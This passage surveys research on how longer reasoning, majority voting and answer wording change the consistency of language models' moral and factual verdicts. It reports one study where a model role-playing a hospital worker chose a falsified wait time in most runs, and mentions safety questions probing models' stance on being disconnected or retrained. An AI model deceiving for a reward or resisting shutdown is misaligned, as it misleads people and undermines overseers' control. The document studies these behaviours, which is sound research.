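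If this explanation is right, longer thinking makes these verdicts more stable by moving them toward the model's usual answer. That would increase both resample stability and framing stability on dilemmas where the model has a strong default, but have little effect where it has none. The gain may also stop early, because in cases where reasoning changed the answer, the provisional verdict settled long before the trace ended.

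### Deliberation compared with other writing

Any text before the answer might change a verdict, so an experiment on moral deliberation needs a control in which the model writes about as much without deliberating. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) included such a control in a study of models that act against their own judgment. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. Reporting a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when told to play Dana and answer with only the letter of an option, it chose 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

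Reblitz-Richardson then had models write up to 512 tokens before acting, either reasoning about what was at stake or restating the situation in detail without evaluating it. For Llama-3.1-8B, across 114 scenarios, the probability of the norm-breaking option was 35 percentage points lower after moral reasoning than after the restatement. Even 64 tokens of reasoning lowered it by 20.5 points. For OLMo-3, across 130 scenarios, the 512-token difference was 7.7 points. The content of the text therefore mattered, not only its length. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the norm at stake to the restatement produced about a third of the effect (uncertainty range 18% to 64%).

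In these scenarios, the norm-following option was almost always the less harmful one too. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson built another 264, in which following an approval procedure lets a loss fall on someone who is absent. Reasoning brought the models' actions closer to the procedure, even though the procedure protected nobody. GPT-OSS-20B broke it to protect the absent person in 140 of 258 usable scenarios without reasoning, and in 65 with reasoning. OLMo-3 also moved toward following the procedure, while Llama-3.1 moved toward contacting the approver, which respects the procedure but comes too late to prevent the loss.

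### Forced answers and short deliberations

Llama-3.1 finished its moral reasoning within 512 tokens in 90% of runs, but OLMo-3 did so in only 8%. If a model had not finished by then, the program forced an answer, so the OLMo-3 result mostly reflects verdicts from unfinished reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson labels this result "truncated reasoning" and does not compare its size with Llama's.

A model that is cut off after 500 tokens of reasoning and forced to answer may have considered only one side, whereas a model that stops by itself at that length has normally weighed the reasons it raised. In *Think Before You Lie*, Gemma's traces typically gave the advantages and drawbacks of honesty, then those of deception, and then a decision. Cutting such a trace halfway would remove the case for deception, so the forced verdict might favour honesty simply because honesty came first. Provisional verdicts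 are also forced answers, so the order of topics may explain some of the apparent early preference for honesty.

Cutting the text can itself shift the choice. When Reblitz-Richardson truncated OLMo-3's neutral restatement, the probability of the norm-breaking option rose by 3.4 points, even though the cut removed no moral argument. With moral reasoning, the probability was still 11.2 points lower than in this truncated control, so truncation does not account for the effect of moral reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson also let OLMo-3 reason for up to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios. In 12 of them, the model made the same decision as when it was forced to decide at 512 tokens, and the four changes went in both directions.

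Cutting a reasoning trace short also has mixed effects on problems with known answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct when only the first quarter of the trace was kept, and shortening traces corrected some wrong answers.

Unnoticed truncation almost reversed the car-wash result. Jo first ran that question with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and thinking appeared to help, with the share of wrong answers ranging from 45% to 95% across the five system prompts. But 35 of the thinking runs had no recommendation, and 31 of those were cut off mid-thought. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the range was 85% to 100% and the benefit disappeared. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 gave complete answers only about 23% of the time with thinking on. The remedy there was to turn thinking off, but a study of how thinking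 affects verdicts can't do that.

### Early guesses that harden

Longer traces may also strengthen an early guess. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory. More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy, and for several models it increased the number of wrong answers. Most of the new errors were on questions that the model had declined to answer with less thinking. In one trace from gpt-oss-20b, "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after the model made up supporting details. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias.

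They also measured where in each trace the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this was 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. But gpt-oss-20b's traces were over eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. It is more telling that the guess then kept recurring, and did so more often in the longer traces.

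Models sometimes settle on a wrong answer only in the second half of their reasoning. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint of the reasoning, and in the rest it took that lead later.

Moral verdicts could also become entrenched during thinking, because a sentence that favours "permissible" becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. A model could invent a motive or a consequence as easily as a supporting fact, and the invention is harder to detect without an answer key. But a model has more legitimate reasons to change direction on a moral question than on a factual one, because thinking can bring out a consideration already in the dilemma but cannot supply a date the model never learned. Many moral verdicts do change during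 thinking. Reasoning overturned deceptive first answers in *Think Before You Lie* and norm-breaking choices in *Principled Under Pressure*. The factual results are a reason to look for entrenchment in moral verdicts, but they don't show how common it is.

When a model becomes entrenched in its first leaning, repeated answers could keep disagreeing if random early tokens set that leaning, while the gap between verdicts under different wordings could widen if the prompt's wording set it. A researcher could distinguish these cases by giving a model two wordings of the same dilemma, forcing a verdict after the first few sentences of reasoning, and checking how often it matches the final verdict in short and long traces.

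## Agreement between repeated answers to one question

Three answers per question, as in Madur's study, can easily miss a minority verdict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers to each question and related their consistency to reasoning length. They asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably.

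When they set the amount of thinking themselves, more thinking made most models' errors slightly more consistent, even though their results can seem to prove that longer thinking makes a model less consistent.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times. Here the model stays fixed and answers the same question repeatedly. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

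error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where both totals run over all the questions. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all of the error comes from answers that change between runs.

In a simple example, each question has two options, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of a right answer, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Two hypothetical models answer the same ten questions, and each gets 30% of its answers wrong.

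| Invented model | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on three questions, always right on seven | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong 30% of the time on every question | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The two models are equally accurate, but rerunning a prompt would only ever change the answers of the model in the bottom row.

Error-incoherence and resample stability can rise together, because error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, and the error can shrink. On a single question in this example, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence equals p, the probability of a right answer. If a model improves from 50% to 90% right, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the agreement between pairs of its answers rises from 50% to 82%. Pairwise agreement equals 1 minus twice the variance and doesn't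 depend on which answer is correct. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means less repeatable answers only if the variance has also risen.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the decomposition based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They found similar patterns with the squared version used in the example.

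### Long questions, long traces and large budgets

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, a test of general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers per question came from ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three answers per set. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore reflects mild changes to the prompt as well as random sampling. In the main GPQA results, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so they could express doubt without switching answers.

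Hägele and colleagues checked their sample size by drawing 100 answers per question from o3-mini. Their estimates averaged over all questions stabilized after about 30 answers, but the estimates for individual questions may not have.

They compared reasoning lengths in three ways that are easy to confuse. In one, they sorted the questions by average reasoning length and found that error-incoherence rose with length on every task. On GPQA, variance itself also rose, and faster than bias, so answers were less repeatable on questions with longer reasoning. Accuracy fell on those questions too, which suggests that their difficulty caused both the longer reasoning and the less repeatable answers.

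Another comparison held the question fixed by splitting the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs of each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but something else could have both lengthened a trace and changed its answer.

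An invented example shows how that could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a model's usual answer is right on one two-option question and wrong on another. Traces that go smoothly stay short and end in the usual answer 90% of the time. Traces that run into a difficulty grow longer and end in the usual answer 60% of the time. Across the two questions, short and long traces are both right half the time, but error-incoherence is 0.18 for short traces and 0.48 for long ones. The difficulty caused both the length and the unusual answers, so cutting the long traces short would not have made them more consistent.

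*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the same result. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the options than a short one, whichever model generates it. This is a conjecture, but the median split cannot rule it out.

The remaining comparison changed the requested budget, from low to high effort for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues plot both effects but don't give numerical values. In their blog post, they call the improvement from larger budgets modest and say that error-incoherence "spikes dramatically" when a model spontaneously reasons for longer than its median on a question.

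The budget comparison is the most useful evidence on whether to ask for more thinking, because users control the budget. It gives no reason to expect a higher setting to make answers less consistent, at least on science questions. The median split is useful as a warning that if one run takes much longer than usual on a question, another run may give a different answer, whether or not the length causes the difference.

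Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they leave room for backtracking and correcting errors. They looked for this in Qwen3's traces by counting occurrences of "Wait" relative to trace length. They found no clear relation with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for questions with more frequent "Waits". Since "Wait" can signal either a useful correction or needless doubt, these results leave the explanation open.

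### Safety questions without a correct answer

The part of the study closest to moral and opinion questions used the human-written portion of a collection called Model-Written Evals. The questions concern matters such as a model's own survival and whether it would accept changes to its training goals. Hägele and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the same prompt, so the variation among them directly measures resample stability.

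Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every sample when asked the same question about being disconnected. However, Hägele and colleagues picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it does not represent the model's usual consistency.

In the multiple-choice format, each question has an option labelled as the aligned answer, and the team measured bias against that option. Error-incoherence again tended to rise with reasoning length, but the team calls these results noisier, and the published graphs omit the question sets with no noticeable trend. The graphs also compare different questions, so difficulty could again explain the trend.

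The team also removed the options and let the models answer freely. A separate program converted each final answer, without its reasoning, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The variance of the answers, measured as their average squared distance from the mean embedding, rose with reasoning length for all the models, with a few exceptions among the question sets. An embedding reflects wording and detail as well as the position taken, so two answers that both accept being switched off can still lie some distance apart. Measuring the stability of verdicts would require classifying each answer as accepting or refusing and comparing the labels.

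The free answers have a variance but no defined bias, because bias is measured from a correct answer and none of these answers is marked as correct. The same problem arises with any contested moral question. A researcher could choose an answer to treat as correct, but error-incoherence would then depend on the researcher's own view of the question. If a model says "permissible" 70% of the time, its error-incoherence in the two-option example is 0.7 when the researcher treats "permissible" as correct and 0.3 when the researcher treats "impermissible" as correct. The variance is 0.21 either way. Variance and pairwise agreement remain meaningful for moral verdicts because neither requires a correct answer.

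### Criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI*

Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper switches between its technical definition and the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM points out that, under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent despite making almost no errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

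Hägele and colleagues stressed that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but RobertM read most of the experiments as showing no change or less incoherence as models grew. In the Qwen3 results, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Errors became less consistent only on the hardest group, and that trend was quite noisy. RobertM also argued that none of these results support conclusions about how superintelligent systems would fail. RobertM did not dispute the results on reasoning length and said Hägele and colleagues could honestly have reported them.

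Members of the research team replied twice in the comments on the post. In one reply, they accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the other, they apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, calling the relationship between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". The abstract on the ICLR conference website still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

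A commenter in the same discussion noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so variation between runs can be part of good play. Similarly, a split verdict can suit a closely balanced moral question.

*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model can make inconsistent errors because it loses track of information given early on, never looks for information it needs, or has values that are poorly calibrated for the case. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency in long traces, and proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. Nobody seems to have run this test on moral verdicts, but it would be easy to adapt. A researcher could insert the dilemma again at the end of each trace and measure whether repeated verdicts agree more often, using irrelevant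 text of the same length as a control.

### When "Wait" spreads the answers

Forcing a model to continue after it has tried to stop has a different effect from raising its budget. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. They repeatedly replaced the end of a trace with "Wait", the method that Muennighoff and colleagues had used on competition problems.

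Accuracy rose and then fell in every setting. On GSM8K's school math problems, the smallest model was right 82.2% of the time when it stopped on its own, after an average of 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Muennighoff and colleagues had not reported a decline of this size.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is largely an illusion. In their explanation, extra thinking spreads the model's answers more widely without improving the reasoning behind them. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which answers lie along a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve centred on the best one. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, and let s be the sum of their variances. Then

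expected reward = exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs).

When the answers cluster tightly around a point far from the best answer, spreading them out lets some land near it, so the expected reward rises. Once s exceeds d², more answers land far away on either side, and the expected reward falls. With d = 3 and a reward curve of variance 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when the answers have variance 1, 0.081 at variance 8 and 0.066 at variance 25. If the answers are centred on the best one, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

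This proves that spread alone could make accuracy rise and then fall, but not that it did so in the experiments. A mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so randomly scattered answers would rarely be right. A gain of five percentage points is easier to explain if some of the re-checking corrected mistakes.

To test the explanation, Ghosal and colleagues froze the smallest model's trace after each "Wait", sampled several answers from it, and calculated their entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when every answer is identical. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 percentage points. Entropy then rose to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary thinking.

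Those figures probably include differences in wording. With 78.3% of answers right, an entropy of 3.0 would require more than a thousand different wrong values per problem. The direction of the change is still informative, but the twelvefold increase on GSM8K overstates how much more the model's solutions disagreed. Unlike rerunning a prompt, the test samples every answer from one trace, so it doesn't measure disagreement between traces.

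The results need not conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues. A larger budget lets a model reason for longer and stop on its own, whereas inserting "Wait" makes it reconsider an answer it has already reached. The forced traces on GSM8K also grew to more than forty times their natural length, on problems the model could usually solve in a few hundred tokens.

If "Wait" did make a model's answers to a yes/no moral question more random, each wording's share of yes verdicts would move toward 50%, and the framing gap would shrink for that reason alone. Researchers who measured only the gap could mistake this randomness for better judgment.

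### Several short traces or one long one

Ghosal and colleagues also compared one extended trace with a majority vote over several independent traces, using the same 16,000-token budget. On GSM8K, a majority vote raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points over ordinary thinking, while one trace extended with "Wait" lowered it by 11.8. An ordinary trace took about 385 tokens, so the budget allowed around forty votes.

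That comparison favours voting because the traces it was compared with had continued well past the point where extra thinking helped. Iacobacci and colleagues provide a harder test, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME that take much longer to solve. In their abstract they recommend self-consistency rather than a larger budget, but their results give plain voting little support. The table shows accuracy at a total budget of 24,000 thinking tokens. In the last column, the model generated three attempts and then combined them in a fourth call, with 6,000 tokens per call.

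| Model | Problems | One trace | Majority of three | Summary of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

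Voting did worse at smaller total budgets. Across all 30 comparisons in which a vote and a single trace had the same total budget, the vote was less accurate in 21, more accurate in 6 and equally accurate in 3. The difference in any single comparison means little, because one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on the 2024 set. Iacobacci and colleagues suspect that their program sometimes failed to extract answers it should have counted. The budgets were also minimums, which the program enforced by adding "Wait", so the actual compute may not have matched exactly.

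The two studies are consistent if voting helps only when each trace has enough tokens to finish. Forty votes take little compute on a problem that needs 385 tokens, but dividing 6,000 tokens among three attempts at a competition problem leaves too few for each attempt. Moral verdicts are closer to the first case. In the studies by Madur, Kraishan and Huang, models typically used between a few and a few thousand reasoning tokens per judgment, so a user could often generate a dozen complete answers with the tokens needed for one very long trace.

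Summarising several attempts did best overall in the AIME tests, matching or beating the single long trace in every row of the table. On a moral question, the summarising call would include the arguments on both sides in its input, while a vote count discards them. But the summary could also hide a real disagreement or introduce a new bias, and results from competition mathematics can't show how often that would happen.

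### Why voting can widen a framing gap

Combining repeated answers reduces sampling noise reliably. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averages of 32 answers had about one thirty-second the variance of single answers. Bias stayed the same, because averaging more answers doesn't change the value they scatter around.

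A majority vote removes noise in a different way, and it does change the average result. Suppose that a model says yes to a moral question 70% of the time under frame A and 30% of the time under frame B. With 21 independent answers under frame A, the majority is yes if at least 11 of them are yes. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 11 to 21, of

C(21, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are yes. The sum is 0.974. By symmetry, the majority under frame B is yes with probability 0.026.

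| Answers per vote | Yes under frame A | Yes under frame B | Agreement between repeated votes in one frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 21 answers per vote, repeating the procedure with the same wording will nearly always give the same verdict, but switching to the other wording will nearly always reverse it. These votes remove almost all the sampling noise and more than double the framing gap, even though the model's underlying tendencies are the same in every row.

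Voting has this effect because it pushes each frame's result toward the verdict that is already more common there. If both frames favour the same verdict, a large enough vote closes the gap. For example, with yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the majority of 21 answers is yes with probabilities of about 1.00 and 0.83, so the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.17. Voting can widen the gap when the wording moves the yes-rate across 50%, which is most likely on closely balanced questions.

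When a question has a correct answer and a model usually gets it wrong, majority voting makes the model's answers more consistent but less accurate. If a model is right 30% of the time on a two-option question, the majority of 21 independent answers will be right only 2.6% of the time. Repeated votes will agree with each other far more often than single answers do, because nearly all of them will be wrong.

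Long reasoning could widen a framing gap in the same way if the model works through several arguments in a trace and then gives the verdict that most of them support. If the wording slightly biases each argument toward one verdict, a trace with many arguments would reach that verdict more reliably than a trace with one. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it would fail if the arguments within a trace corrected one another's bias instead of sharing it.

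Reporting the share of yes answers instead of the majority avoids the problem while keeping the benefits of repeated sampling. In the example, the shares would settle near 70% and 30%, so the gap would stay at 0.40 and both figures would show how divided the model was. Another option is to split the samples equally between the two wordings and pool them. The pooled share would be about 50%, showing that the model has no settled verdict on the question.

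## Answer words, labels and option order

Two prompts can describe a dilemma identically but differ in answer format. One may ask for "yes" or "no" and the other for a letter, or they may list the two options in opposite orders. These differences can have a large effect on framing stability. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings based on such questions do not hold up.

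### The yes–no bias

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In their second study, which had 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while the participants did not. Cheung and colleagues found that, because of this bias, rephrasing the question could change the decision without changing the physical action. They also found omission bias, a separate preference for inaction over action.

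As a hypothetical example, a model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise to help a stranger, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes doing so. A user who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was against breaking the promise, and one who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

A person with no view could honestly answer "no" to both questions, so the pattern isn't always a contradiction. Huang gives two reasons to doubt that neutrality explains it in language models. Models nearly always took a side when they could answer in their own words. And of two models that were close to neutral on almost every dilemma, one answered "no" to nearly everything, while the other showed almost no preference for either word.

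### Huang's crossed design

A model's "no" can reflect a verdict against the action, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards whichever option the prompt lists last. Huang wrote prompts that vary these factors independently and made 1.35 million calls across the 23 model configurations. The main analysis uses 18 of the 20 dilemmas, leaving out the two veterinary ones. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule.

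Huang first estimated each model's stance from ratings instead of yes/no questions. The model rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the wording, the scale and the scale's direction. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the greater-good option minus the average rating of the other, and ranges from −1 to 1.

The yes/no questions about the greater-good course of action come in pairs that differ in one word, with "Do you APPROVE" in one and "Do you OPPOSE" in the other. A consistent model gives them opposite answers. Let d be the probability that the model supports the course of action when the question uses "approve", minus the same probability when it uses "oppose". Then d is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always answers "no", and 1 for one that always answers "yes". On a single dilemma, the absolute value of d is the framing gap between the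 two questions.

Huang also varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first. This splits d into two parts:

answer-word pull = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position pull = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, d averaged −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang splits this into an answer-word pull of −0.70, a strong preference for "no", and a position pull of −0.21, a weaker preference for the option listed last. Together they imply a d of about −0.48 when "no" comes first. A test that used only the usual "yes or no" order could not have separated the two pulls.

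The answer-word pull still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for agreeing to whatever the question proposes. To separate these, Huang replaced the answer words with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order, giving eight prompts per dilemma. Averaging over the eight prompts cancels the effects of stance, letter and position. The remaining effect is verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer whichever letter stands for it and whatever it affirms.

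GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning effort set to "none" had the largest verdict attachment, at 0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). Its yes/no contrast was only −0.08, so it would have passed the standard test. Huang interprets this to mean that the attachment was also present in the yes/no questions, but that a test that only reverses them could not detect it. The letter code itself may also have created some of the attachment. Luna's result also depended on how the question was reversed. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" meant the opposite course, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping one verb. Luna's verdict attachment then fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, and every interval included zero, while a pull of −0.29 toward "no" appeared in the yes/no questions.

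### What thinking did to each component

Seven of the ten models had both a setting without thinking and a setting that produced at least some thinking. The table shows their average contrasts as the thinking setting rises. The last column gives the change in the overall contrast from the lowest setting to the highest, using only prompts with readable answers at both.

| Model and settings | Overall contrast | Answer-word pull | Position pull | Change in overall contrast (95% interval) |
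|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off / 8,000-token ceiling | −0.91 / −0.22 | −0.70 / −0.15 | −0.21 / −0.07 | +0.70 (0.56 to 0.82) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off / 8,000-token ceiling | −0.74 / −0.42 | −0.40 / −0.28 | −0.33 / −0.15 | +0.31 (0.23 to 0.40) |
| Claude Opus 5, off / max | −0.32 / −0.04 | −0.23 / −0.06 | −0.09 / +0.02 | +0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off / max | −0.27 / −0.18 | −0.15 / −0.16 | −0.13 / −0.02 | +0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
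| GPT-5.4-mini, none / low / high | +0.01 / +0.19 / +0.11 | +0.01 / +0.18 / +0.10 | +0.01 / +0.01 / +0.01 | +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| GPT-5.5, none / low / high | +0.01 / −0.05 / −0.04 | +0.03 / −0.06 / −0.04 | −0.02 / +0.01 / 0.00 | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none / low / high | −0.08 / −0.07 / −0.09 | −0.03 / −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.05 / −0.05 / −0.08 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) |

Turning thinking on clearly reduced bias in the three models with the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 toward zero, mostly because the answer-word pull weakened. The exact size of this change is uncertain because, with thinking off, only 43% of the model's sets of four matched prompts had four readable answers. Haiku 4.5 had fewer gaps in its data and moved in the same direction. Huang also tried other label pairs, including numerals, symbols and yes/no words in four languages. With thinking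 off, Sonnet 4.5's pull toward word-like labels was 0.37 stronger than its pull toward arbitrary ones. With thinking on, the difference was −0.01.

Sonnet 4.6 seems to have lost its position pull and kept its answer-word pull. The position pull moved 0.13 toward zero (0.02 to 0.26), while the change in the answer-word pull could have been zero. Both findings held under the more lenient parser. But it is doubtful that thinking caused the change in position pull. The position pull had already halved under an 8,000-token ceiling and low effort, where the typical call had almost no thinking. The maximum-effort run was also later than the others, so drift in the model could explain part of the change.

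With GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning effort made the contrast worse. It rose by 0.17 from no effort to low effort (0.03 to 0.33), then fell by 0.08 from low to high (0.03 to 0.13). Comparing only "none" with "high" would have shown no clear effect, while comparing only "low" with "high" would have suggested that thinking helps. Nearly all of the change was in the answer-word pull, this time toward "yes".

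Luna's overall contrast stayed flat while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. The same decline appeared when the labels were 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, or Chinese words for yes and no, but attachment rose from 0.20 to about 0.29 when they were "I do" and "I do not". The flat yes/no contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because, at high effort, Luna skipped thinking on 62% of the yes/no prompts but only 21% of the A/B prompts, so the two measures did not test the same amount of thinking.

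At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on any of the yes/no prompts, so its results should have matched those with thinking off. Its average support for the greater-good course still differed by 0.09 between the two settings (0.03 to 0.17). Changes of that size elsewhere in the data may therefore come from the setting itself or from chance, rather than from thinking. The intervals, which rest on at most 18 dilemmas, are also somewhat too narrow. In Huang's simulations, 95% intervals built this way contained the true value about 90% of the time.

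The rating questions also test framing stability, because their 24 versions should all produce the same stance. The spread between versions, after subtracting sampling noise, fell by 0.09 for Haiku 4.5 with thinking, by 0.04 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.05 for GPT-5.5 at high effort. For the other models in the table, the change was not distinguishable from zero. In the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation in ratings across versions came from the wording and 10% from repeated sampling, so repeating a question with the same wording would have missed most of the instability.

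### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A small framing gap can mean that the wording hardly affects a model, or that the model leans so strongly one way that the wording can't change its verdict. Huang separates these with a two-parameter model:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p₊ is the probability that the model supports a course when the frame favours it, and p₋ is the same probability when the frame opposes it. Susceptibility, m, is how far the frame shifts the effective stance. The parameter s sets how sharply the verdict responds to that stance. When s is large, the model gives mixed verdicts over a wide range of stances. A model with a small s, which Huang calls decisive, switches abruptly from nearly always "no" to nearly always "yes" as the stance crosses the tipping point.

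The next table uses invented values for illustration. It holds m at 0.2 and lowers s, as longer thinking might. The last column gives pairwise agreement, averaged over the two frames.

| Stance θ | s | Support under favourable frame | Support under unfavourable frame | Framing gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
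| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Lowering s removes the framing gap on the dilemma where the model has a clear stance, but makes the gap more than four times as large on the close dilemma. Agreement between repeated answers rises in both cases. The effect on the gap depends on whether the frame can push the stance across zero, which it can whenever θ is smaller in size than m. Majority voting widens a framing gap on close questions for much the same reason.

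Some evidence suggests that thinking lowers s. Huang ran two open-weight models, whose token probabilities are visible, with thinking off and on. With thinking on, s fell from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron-3-Nano. Temperature does not explain the drop, since the sampled answers matched the visible probabilities at a temperature close to 1, while s was far lower. Thinking also made Qwen's ratings vary much less between equivalent questions, but Nemotron's varied as much as before, and its bias on binary questions grew.

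Results for the commercial models were also mixed. In the fits for answer words, s fell in all four Claude models in the earlier table but rose slightly in the three GPT models between no effort and high effort. The value of m also changed, although the illustration holds it fixed. For GPT-5.4-mini, m rose from about zero to 0.21 at low effort, which suggests that a short trace made this model more susceptible to the answer word. For Haiku 4.5, m fell from 0.42 to 0.17 and s fell from 0.38 to 0.14 with thinking. With those values, the formula gives a framing gap on a perfectly balanced dilemma of about 0.50 without thinking and 0.54 with it, while at a stance of 0.3 the gap falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Thinking therefore reduced the number of dilemmas on which the answer word affected Haiku's verdict, but did little to reduce the effect on the closest ones.

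These fits describe averages better than individual questions. Huang used Haiku's values with thinking off to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes/no answers. Huang predicted an average answer-word pull of −0.44 and observed −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32. Across the individual dilemmas, predictions and results were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 for answer words and 0.39 for position. The old average position pull was a better predictor than the formula.

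### Position lock

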